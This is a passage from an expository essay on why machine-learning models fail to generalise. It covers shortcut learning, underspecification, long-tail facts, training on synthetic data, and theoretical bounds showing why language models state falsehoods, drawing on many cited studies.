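The true cause's accuracy stays at 0.90, so the learner switches to it once $0.45q$ exceeds 0.05, or $q$ exceeds one ninth. When $q$ is 10 percent, the learner still uses the shortcut. When $q$ is 12 percent, it uses the true cause, and its accuracy where the link is broken rises from 50 to 90 percent.

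If inputs from the two sources look different, a large, flexible model can score even higher by using the shortcut in one source and the true cause in the other. With $q$ at 20 percent, it would score 94 percent overall, compared with 90 percent using the true cause alone. The model would then pass tests on both sources, but nobody could predict what it would do on a third.

### Models with equal scores

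In this example, training favors the shortcut because it scores better. But sometimes a sound rule scores just as well, and the training data doesn't determine which one the model learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally on fresh examples from the same source. Which model a developer gets may depend on something arbitrary, such as the random numbers that set the initial parameters.

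They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long people stay infectious. The early data reveal only this difference, so they can't distinguish a transmission rate of 0.3 a day with ten days of infectiousness from a rate of 0.7 with two days. Both give growth of 0.2 a day. But the model predicts that 30 percent of the population will be infected at once at the peak in the first case, and under 5 percent in the second.

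The same thing happens in neural networks. D'Amour's team, mostly at Google, trained a common image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. The classifiers averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on the usual test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Pairs of these classifiers disagreed on about a quarter of ordinary photographs of certain objects, and on about half of the photographs that showed those objects in unusual settings.

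They also trained ten versions of a system that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Performance varied more between versions on a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two versions with nearly identical calibration on the familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one. The standard test doesn't reveal these differences, which is a problem for a tool meant for clinics with varied equipment.

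A larger classifier with much more pretraining data was more accurate on average, getting 55.5 percent of the pixelated pictures right. But its versions still differed, and on low-contrast pictures they differed more than the smaller classifier's did, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points against 0.8. Scale therefore improved robustness without consistently making it more predictable.

### Prediction and causation

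The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a more fundamental objection. He arranges questions on a ladder with three rungs: which things occur together, what happens if someone intervenes, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. Data about which things occur together aren't in general enough to answer questions about interventions without assumptions about what causes what.

D'Amour and colleagues cite a system for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around some lesions. In Pearl's notation, $P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{ink})$ is high because doctors mark the lesions that worry them. But $P(\text{cancer} \mid do(\text{ink}))$, the probability of cancer when someone draws a mark regardless of how the lesion looks, is no higher than usual. The loss depends only on the first quantity, so the best predictor for those training pictures has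 to use the ink.

Bernhard Schölkopf, a machine-learning researcher, connects this to distribution shift. Causal mechanisms tend to stay the same when circumstances change, while many correlations don't, so a model that had learned the mechanisms should perform better in new conditions. Some researchers have tried to build on this idea by training models on data from several environments and looking for relationships that hold in all of them.

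Correcting a model after training is harder. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that averages a model's predictions over versions of an input edited to vary the shortcut. The paper proves that, with the right weights, this average is the best predictor that ignores the shortcut. But those weights depend on the training data, and in general one can't work them out from the finished model and unlabelled test cases. The paper's practical method still performed nearly as well as models fine-tuned on data without the shortcut.

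Pearl's point is strongest against systems that only observe. A language model's training text includes reports of experiments and explanations of their results, and in reinforcement learning the model's own actions affect its score. The model therefore has some information about interventions, but whether it uses that information has to be tested. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which models answered questions about interventions as if they were about correlations. It also describes large gains in accuracy after training on artificial causal problems, though those gains could reflect either causal reasoning or new shortcuts.

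### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

In the worked example, a learner that switches to the shortcut gains 5 points in familiar conditions and loses 40 where the link no longer holds. The best evidence against the critics is that better test scores usually don't come with worse performance elsewhere, whereas they often would if this example were typical.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of more than 3,000 models in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. After a rescaling that stretches out differences near 0 and 100 percent, the results mostly fell on a straight line. For 219 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, accuracy on the original test accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected one. For satellite images from later years, scored by accuracy in the worst-performing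 region, the figure was 98.4 percent. Old and new methods fell on the same line, and models that were more accurate in familiar conditions were almost always more accurate in unfamiliar ones.

This trend doesn't contradict the differences between D'Amour's classifiers, because it spans models of widely varying accuracy, and models with the same score can still differ. The trend also has exceptions. In one test, models looked for tumours in tissue samples from a hospital absent from their training data. Among models that scored 95 percent on samples from familiar hospitals, accuracy on samples from the new one ranged from about 50 percent, no better than chance, to 95 percent.

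ImageNet classifiers that score higher on the original test also tend to score higher on a new one, but this does not mean that the gap between the two scores closes. Classifiers typically lost about 12 points on the new test, although people do equally well on both. Training on more data from the same source raised scores on both tests, but it did not improve the new-test score expected for a given original score.

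To measure such a shift, researchers use effective robustness, the accuracy a model has in unfamiliar conditions beyond what its familiar accuracy predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f))$$

Here $f$ is the model and $\beta$ is the curve fitted to ordinary models. A model on the curve scores zero, however accurate it is.

OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures paired with text from the web, was well above the curve, losing only 6 points on the new ImageNet test. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five explanations: the amount of data, its variety, the use of language in training, the use of language in testing, and the loss function. To isolate the effect of language in training, they recovered the original Flickr captions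 for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one model on the captions and another on the usual labels. The captions made little or no difference to robustness. Only changing the source of the pictures produced large gains. Earlier experiments had already ruled out the number of pictures as the explanation.

*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the source of CLIP's robustness an open question. If Fang and colleagues are right, though, developers could reduce this kind of failure without a new learning method, which counts against the claim that only a redesign will help. But they would need more varied data, and collecting more of the same kind would not be enough.

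### Shortcuts in recent models

Tests in 2025 and early 2026 suggest that leading models still relied on shortcuts, even though they had trained on far more varied data than CLIP had.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, gave six models 175 medical questions that clinicians judged unanswerable without the accompanying image. GPT-5 got 66.3 percent right with the images and 37.7 percent without them, while guessing would give 20 percent. When the team replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without images dropped to 20 percent, which suggests that it had been exploiting familiar combinations of questions and options. GPT-4o scored only 3.4 percent without images because it often declined to answer, which is what a doctor would want.

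For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues also swapped the image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent, though they acknowledge that some of the new images may simply have been harder to read. They also found that newer models did modestly better under these stricter conditions.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept on average 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on six visual tests when the images were missing. The team then trained a small text-only model on the public questions from a chest X-ray test, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat the leading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. These results mainly show a weakness in the tests. A model that can answer without an image may still use one when it is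 provided, but a high score on such a test is not evidence that it does.

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on correlations between a sentence's grammatical structure and its subject area. The evidence is weaker for leading systems. The paper calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because their training data are not public, and its experiments did not include reasoning models.

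### Fractured representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) offers a newer hypothesis that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations", even in models that give the right answers. A representation is fractured if the model has several separate mechanisms for what should be one concept, such as addition. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other.

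Kumar and colleagues take their main evidence from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by turning the coordinates of every point into a colour. Visitors chose the pictures they liked, and the site produced mutated offspring. One line of descent ended in a picture of a skull. The researchers then trained a second network in the usual way until it drew practically the same skull.

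No test of the output could have told the two networks apart, but they were very different inside. The bred network had symmetry in its early layers and used it for both halves of the face. Changing one of its connections might widen the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network assembled the skull from irregular patterns, with no symmetry until the last layer, and changing a connection only distorted the picture.

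The skull example is far removed from language models, for which the evidence is more anecdotal. GPT-3 could add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but it answered ten all three times it was asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 got such sums right. Kumar and colleagues accept that more examples may have merged the separate mechanisms into one, but they say GPT-4 might instead have just covered more cases. They found a similar split in GPT-4o, which could replace numbers at given positions in a list but failed to do the same with words in a sentence.

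They also argue that more data can't fully solve the problem, because data is always scarce at the frontier of knowledge, and fracture should therefore do the most harm there. Models have since helped to prove previously unproved theorems, which counts against a strong version of this argument, although in mathematics a verifier can reject failed attempts.

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, offer better evidence from language models. They gave 13 open models the same sums in numerals and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4 percent in numerals, 36.4 in English words and 6.8 in Italian. They then located the 1 percent of internal units that contributed most to the answers in each format. Few of the units for numerals were also among those for words, and models with more overlap did better on the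 English sums. When a sum in words barely engaged the units for numerals, the answer was almost always wrong.

This roughly matches what Kumar and colleagues would predict. But the models had at most 32 billion parameters and no post-training, so the result may not hold for a leading reasoning model. De Varda and colleagues also say they have no theory of why the overlap matters.

Even if fracture is common, it may not be inevitable. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) got ordinary training to produce more orderly picture networks by removing redundant units and choosing the right number of layers. They scored each network by the share of its connections they could alter while keeping the picture recognisable. Their best networks scored between 0.18 and 0.28, while those pruned by standard methods scored zero. The order disappeared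 if the network had too many or too few layers.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, instead change what training optimises. They add a second network that learns to compress the first network's internal activity, and penalise the first when its activity is hard to compress. In one experiment, a small language-model-style network learned division in modular arithmetic, where numbers return to 0 after 96, like hours on a clock. With ordinary training, it fitted its examples within 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve problems it had not seen. With the penalty, the typical network needed about a twelfth as many steps. Two of the team, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had also worked on the skull study, which suggested that escaping fracture might take an open-ended search like Picbreeder's. They now think a suitable penalty during ordinary training may be enough.

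## Failures traced to the training data

Fang and colleagues' results suggest that developers can make models more robust by training them on more varied data. But much of the world's variety lies in what researchers call the long tail, the many cases that are each rare but together common. Few people ask about any one village, beetle or minor poet, yet a large share of all questions concern something equally obscure. On this account, models fail on such cases because the training data contain too few examples of each, and collecting more data helps only slowly.

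### The arithmetic of rare facts

Suppose there are a billion facts, and that people write about each one, and ask about it, in proportion to 1/rank. The hundredth most popular fact then comes up a hundredth as often as the first. Suppose also that a model learns a fact once it has seen a fixed number of mentions. If it has learned the $r$ most popular facts, the share of questions it can answer is

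$$\text{coverage}(r) = \frac{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{r}}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{10^9}} \approx \frac{\ln r + 0.58}{21.3}$$

Ten times as much data contains ten times as many mentions of every fact, so the model learns ten times as many facts. That adds $\ln 10$, or 2.3, to the numerator, which raises coverage by about 11 percentage points.

| Facts learned | Share of all facts | Share of questions answered |
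|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 67.6% |
| 10 million | 1% | 78.4% |
| 100 million | 10% | 89.2% |
| 1 billion | 100% | 100% |

A model that has learned one fact in a thousand can answer two-thirds of the questions, so it will seem very knowledgeable. Each further 11 percentage points of coverage requires ten times as much data as the previous 11. Coverage reaches 100 percent only because the example assumes a finite list of facts.

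The result also depends on how quickly popularity falls with rank. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) found that the frequency of scholarly concepts falls roughly as 1/rank^1.23. With that exponent and an endless list of facts, each tenfold increase in data would remove about 35 percent of the remaining errors, so the error rate would keep falling but never reach zero.

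The long tail may help explain why scaling laws look as they do. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) reports that, as models grew, loss fell along a power law when some facts were much more common than others, but not when all were equally common. Models learned the most common facts first when frequencies were unequal.

### Document counts and accuracy

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested how much real models depend on repetition. For each trivia question, they counted the documents in the models' training text that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet was born. BLOOM, a public model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when about ten documents matched, and more than 55 percent when about 10,000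 did. The counts are rough, since only 60 percent of the matching documents that the team read were relevant to the question.

Accuracy on a fact rises gradually, by about ten points for each tenfold increase in the documents that mention it, and doesn't jump at a fixed number of mentions. *LMEnt* (2025), which followed models through pretraining, also found no sharp threshold. Between two checkpoints, a model learned 8 percent of the facts that had appeared ten times or fewer, and forgot about 5 percent of those that had appeared more than a thousand times.

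Kandpal and colleagues found that people who could see the background text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions aren't inherently harder. The team also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents that matched a sample of the questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents, while both models did badly on questions that had few. This is good evidence that the matching documents cause the higher accuracy.

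Larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy rose slowly with size. The team extrapolated BLOOM's trend on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and estimated that a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match human performance, over five million times BLOOM's size. The paper's introduction gives a quadrillion, a thousand times fewer, for a similar goal, so neither estimate is very reliable. Adding more web pages didn't look promising either. Document counts in five separate text collections were closely correlated, so facts that are rare in one tend to be rare in the others.

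Image models show a similar pattern. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five collections of captioned images, then tested 34 models that recognise or generate images. Performance on a concept rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in its frequency. If going from 100 examples to 1,000 brings a certain gain, the same gain again requires 10,000 examples. The trend held for models trained without the 50 million images most similar to the test images.

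More than two-thirds of the concepts hardly appeared in the data. On a new test of 290 rare ones, including eggnog and the wormsnake, 40 recognition models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. The gap was narrower for the more capable models. These comparisons are mostly between different concepts, so they don't directly show how much adding pictures of wormsnakes would help models recognize them. Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment is stronger evidence on that point.

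### Model size and rare topics

More recent work gives size more credit. Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. They scored each reference for whether it was real, accurate and relevant. For 16 models of known size, they fitted the formula

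$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The formula accounts for 60 percent of the variation. It implies that making a model ten times larger helps about as much as multiplying the literature on a topic by 1,600.

The smallest models mostly filled in a template for their references. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book with different dates. Qwen3 8B cited a "Smith" on all 24 topics. Larger models recalled real papers, including less famous ones. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B got right had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

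DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarer topic, although the constants in their formula give closer to 33 trillion. A model of either size would be enormously expensive, but both figures are far below the quintillion parameters that Kandpal's group projected. The study is observational, and Smith co-founded the service that graded the references. His co-authors checked 288 of its verdicts with human reviewers and found none that passed a fabricated reference as real.

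A model can also fail to produce a fact that it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish this failure from a failure to store the fact. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to where the fact appears. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it without the passage.

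GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but failed to recall 26 to 34 percent when they answered immediately and 11 to 12 percent when they could reason first. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages, nearly as many as the 99.5 percent from the most-visited. But without reasoning first, it recalled only 63.3 percent of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6 percent of the stored popular ones. Reasoning before answering raised its recall of the rare facts by 20 percentage points.

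These results suggest that scale has largely solved the problem of storing facts like these, though Wikipedia is a favourable case because it covers relatively prominent subjects and developers are likely to include it in training. Storage capacity does not look like an obstacle. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate that models can hold about two bits of knowledge per parameter, which would give a model of 70 billion parameters 140 bits for each of a billion facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were missing fell from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion, while the share that were stored but not recalled grew. Larger models of the same kind may therefore store more facts without becoming equally better at recalling them.

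### Memorising rare cases

A model has to memorise a minor poet's birthplace because it can't be worked out from the birthplaces of other poets. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) proved that the most accurate learners have to memorise when the data is long-tailed, although machine-learning courses have traditionally treated memorisation as a fault.

He defines how far a learner has memorised an example as the difference that including the example makes:

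$$\text{mem} = \Pr[\text{right} \mid \text{trained with it}] - \Pr[\text{right} \mid \text{trained without it}]$$

Suppose a collection of 50,000 pictures contains a single photograph of a bird seen from below in fog. Memorising it will help with other pictures if such photographs make up one in 50,000 of all the pictures the system will meet, but will hardly ever matter if they make up one in ten million. A single example isn't enough to determine which is true. A system that ignores all such examples to avoid the useless ones will also lose the useful ones, so it should memorise them all.

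Feldman considers 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 kinds of case whose frequencies follow the 1/rank pattern. About 17 percent of the examples are the only one of their kind. If the task is to sort cases into ten classes, the best possible learner gets about 15 percent wrong, and one that doesn't memorise the single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

Feldman's argument defends current learning methods against the charge that they merely memorise, since any good method would have to memorise too. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further and argues that memorised rare cases can help a model handle new combinations of them. But the best learner in Feldman's example still makes errors, because some kinds of case never appear in its data. For language models, the number of facts that appear exactly once in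 the training data also sets a lower limit on how often a pretrained model states falsehoods.

### Errors, outdated facts and conflicts

Memorisation is harmful when the data are wrong. *SoK* (2023) explains that a mislabelled example looks statistically the same during training as a useful example of something rare. A learner that memorises useful rare examples will therefore also memorise mislabelled ones.

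*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) puts the error rate in training data at 2 to 3 percent. If 3 percent of mentions are wrong, a model that has seen a fact once has a 3 percent chance of learning it wrong. If it has seen three independent mentions and goes with the majority, the chance falls below 0.3 percent. Repetition therefore corrects errors about popular subjects but not obscure ones. Nor does it help when websites copy a mistake from each other, because the copies are not independent.

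Collections of captioned pictures can be much worse. Udandarao and colleagues found that the picture and its caption had no concept in common in 5 percent of the pairs in one collection and 36 percent in another.

Mohsin and colleagues also say that more than half of the data is stale after six months. Prices, office-holders and software instructions change, but Dante's birthplace doesn't, so the claim can't be true of facts in general. More text from the same period can make the problem worse. A minister who served for ten years will appear on far more web pages than a successor who took office last month, so a model that follows the most common answer will name the wrong person. This may be one source of the outdated answers that Full Fact found.

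When sources conflict, pretraining teaches a model to reproduce the disagreement. Suppose 70 percent of pages give one date for a battle and 30 percent give another. If the model assigns the first date a probability of $p$, its average loss is

$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p$ is 0.7. Software that picks answers according to these probabilities will give the second date three times in ten, so the same question gets different answers on different days. More data in the same proportions only makes the model's estimate of 70 percent more precise. Developers can use post-training to make it prefer one date, but somebody has to know which is right.

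### The supply of text

If rare cases need so much data, there may not be enough. *Will we run out of data?*, a 2024 study by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published by Epoch AI, estimates that the usable stock of public text written by people is equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The estimate starts from Google's index of roughly 250 billion web pages, which the team estimated to contain about 510 trillion tokens. They assumed that developers could use only 10 to 40 percent of this after removing duplicates and poor text. They then raised the estimate because a model can learn more by training on the same text several times, though each repetition adds less. Under ordinary practice, repetition can make a dataset worth at most about five times its size.

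The largest training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens, and Villalobos and colleagues found that dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the largest sets would reach 300 trillion tokens in just under four years. Allowing for uncertainty, the researchers expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. OpenAI's pretraining loss was still falling quickly in 2026, so any shortage had not yet stopped progress there.

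In the simple model of a billion facts, going from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens, or about one and a half tenfold increases, would raise coverage by about 16 points. That gain is worthwhile, but it can't be repeated because it would use up the remaining text.

### Training on text from other models

Developers could instead train on synthetic data generated by other models. A lot of it will reach them anyway as people post AI-written text online. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested the effect of training on such data over several generations of models. They fine-tuned a language model of 125 million parameters on a collection of articles and had it write a continuation of every passage. They then trained the next model on those continuations and repeated the process.

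Later models increasingly wrote text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some errors that it would never have produced. The team calls this degeneration model collapse, and it begins with the loss of rare cases. If something makes up one in a million cases and a model generates a million samples, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them will contain it. The next model can't learn what isn't in its data, so the loss is permanent. In theory, repeating the process for long enough leaves only one kind of output.

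The setup was harsh, because each new model trained only on the previous one's output. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10 percent of the original text in every round, performance fell only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared training runs in which each round's new data replaced the old data with runs in which it was added to the old data. Language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters got steadily worse when synthetic stories replaced the earlier ones, but stayed as good or improved when the stories accumulated.

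A mathematical analysis of simpler, linear models shows why. If synthetic data replace the old data, each round adds one unit of error, so the total after 100 rounds is 100 units. If the data accumulate, round $i$ adds only $1/i^2$ units, because all the earlier data dilute the latest model's mistakes. The total after 100 rounds is then 1.6 units, and it can never exceed 1.65.

A larger dataset isn't enough by itself to prevent model collapse. If developers discard the old data but generate $i$ times as much in round $i$ as in the first round, that round adds $1/i$ units of error. The total is only 5.2 after 100 rounds, but it grows without limit. This fits a theorem in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) that, for unbiased estimates, the sample must grow faster than in proportion to the number of rounds for repeated training to avoid collapse.

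The reply to Shumailov's group is convincing about total collapse, since developers have no reason to delete their old data, but it is less reassuring about rare cases. The "real" stories in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment were themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they are a poor test of whether the variety in human writing survives. When the team trained image generators on accumulating pictures of faces, error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the reply, found eight definitions of model collapse across 28 publications. They argue that the catastrophic versions mostly depend on unrealistic assumptions, but they consider the loss of rare cases a real threat.

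### Rewritten text and checkable practice

Synthetic data can also speed up training if developers mix it with human text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on various mixtures. With larger amounts of training data, models reached the same loss five to ten times faster when a third of the data was web pages rephrased by another model. Rephrased pages alone were no better than ordinary ones, and newly generated "textbooks" alone were notably worse.

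The benefit also depended on the proportion of textbooks. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook ordinary web text after about 20 billion tokens, while one with two-thirds stayed behind it. Using a generator larger than about 8 billion parameters didn't reliably produce better data. These results measure average loss, which can improve even as the model gets worse on rare facts. Rephrasing a page may make its facts easier to learn, but it can't add facts that were never written down.

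Models can also generate synthetic data by practicing on tasks with checkable answers, while a verifier removes the wrong ones. The collapse experiments had no such filter. The supply of human text also doesn't limit how many attempts a model can make. The progress of reasoning models in mathematics and programming suggests that this practice works well where a verifier exists.

Practice on answers that a program can check is less obviously a remedy for errors about rarely mentioned facts. A program can check a new proof, but it can't check a poet's birthplace without a record of it. Practice may still help models use facts they have already stored. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, models trained to reason recovered, by reasoning, 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly. The tests compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off, so they don't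 show how much of that ability came from practice.

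## Why language models state falsehoods

Gaps in the training data explain why a model doesn't know a minor poet's birthplace, but not why it names a town when it could say "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining leaves a model with a tendency to state falsehoods, even if everything in its training text is true. They argue that later training fails to remove this tendency because developers judge models by tests on which a guess scores better than an admission of ignorance.

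The team, mostly at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, none in autumn, when he was born.

### The Is-It-Valid problem

The first part of the argument connects writing true statements with recognising them. The plausible statements of some kind, such as claims about people's birthdays, are divided into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. The Is-It-Valid problem is to decide which set a statement belongs to. Half of the test statements come from the same source as the training text, which the team assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are picked at random from $E$.

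Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. Kalai and colleagues treat the model as accepting a statement if that probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and as rejecting it otherwise. The share of test statements that the model misjudges is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. The share of its own output that is false is $\text{err}$. For any model, they prove that

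$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways a model can misjudge a statement. One is to accept an error. Each error appears in the test with probability $1/(2|E|)$, but the model writes each error it accepts with probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as high.

It can also reject a true statement. Suppose the true statements it rejects make up a tenth of the training text, and so a twentieth of the test. If the model's probabilities match the text overall, about a tenth of its output will also fall below the threshold. Most of that tenth must be errors, since there are only $|V|$ true statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most $1/|E|$.

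The term $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. A question about someone's birthday, for example, has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. A yes-or-no question has one of each, which makes the bound trivial, so the paper proves a separate theorem for multiple choice.

The last term, $\delta$, measures poor calibration as the gap between the share of the training text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's output that does. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small because it adjusts the model to lower its loss. If a model gave too little probability to the statements above the threshold, raising all of those probabilities by the same factor would lower the loss.

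For example, suppose the training source mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often. A model has learned 800 of them, and for the other 200 it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. With 364 wrong dates for each person, there are 364,000 possible errors. Each claim about an unknown birthday gets a probability of 1 in 365,000, just below the threshold, so the model rejects the 200 true claims along with the false ones. True claims make up half the test, and the model misclassifies a fifth of them, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.1. With $\delta$ at zero, the bound is $0.2 - 1/364$, or 19.7 percent. The model's actual error rate is 19.9 percent, because it picks an unknown person a fifth of the time and then gets the date wrong 364 times in 365.

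Suppose the model outputs "I don't know" for those 200 people. Its error rate drops to zero. But if the training text never contains such answers, a fifth of the model's output is now statements that never appear in that text. This raises $\delta$ to 0.2, and the bound no longer rules out an error rate of zero. A model can therefore avoid these errors, but only by departing from the text it was trained to imitate.

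For this reason, Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have only been pretrained. A system that answers from a database of questions and answers or a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates. Mohsin and colleagues make a different argument, based on the limits of what computers can calculate, that any language model will hallucinate to some extent.

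### Facts that appear once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) had already proved a version of the result for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The error rate on such facts depends on how many are missing from the training data.

Nobody can count the facts missing from the data directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often they will come up. If you remove one mention of a person's birthday at random, the chance that the birthday appears nowhere else in the data is the share of birthday mentions that are the only one for that person. The 2025 paper calls this share the singleton rate. It also estimates how often the next birthday will be new, because the next mention is in nearly the same position as the one removed.

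If 20 percent of the birthday mentions in the training text are singletons, meaning birthdays mentioned only once, then about 20 percent of future mentions will concern birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated base model supplies dates for these people as readily as the training text does. Each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so the model gets about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The singletons are used only to estimate the share of unseen birthdays. The model may well have memorised the singletons, and its errors fall on the birthdays it never saw.

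The 2025 theorem extends this to models that answer questions and can abstain. With at least 99 percent probability,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $|E_c|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays with 100 million mentions, a singleton rate of 20 percent and perfect calibration, the guaranteed error rate is 18 percent. The theorem also describes a calibrated learner that errs at most 20.1 percent of the time in the same conditions, so the bound can't be much improved.

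The theorem still holds when the training text includes examples of "I don't know", so adding more of them would not be enough to solve the problem. Writers admit ignorance about things they don't know, and imitating them does not train a model to admit ignorance about things missing from its own data.

The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so making a base model larger can't lower this limit. More data can lower it if it repeats facts that were previously rare. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections a constant share of distinct items appears only once, however large the collection grows. More data can still lower the limit in such collections, because the limit depends on these items' share of all mentions, which can fall even while their share of distinct items stays the same.

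Vempala described the 2025 work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The team has since cited a follow-up by Miao and Kearns that largely confirms the relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

### Falsehoods about familiar facts

The singleton bound explains why models rarely get national capitals wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training data, but not why they invent references, the best-known kind of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala observe that even a paper nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' web pages, on their CVs and in several indexes. They conclude that invented references are not statistically necessary, and suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. This fits Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models recall more real papers.

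The more general Is-It-Valid bound does cover such errors, because a model can also misclassify statements when its design suits the task badly. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, common in the 1980s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", a trigram model uses only the words "out of" in both cases. It therefore gives "her mind" and "his mind" the same probabilities in both sentences and must be wrong at least half the time. A model that used more of the preceding words could avoid this error, but training a trigram model on more data would not help.

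This generality is also a weakness. The bound shows that errors of judgement lead to errors in writing, but it doesn't show what causes the errors of judgement in a given model. A high $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ can come from missing facts, an unsuitable design or unfamiliar questions.

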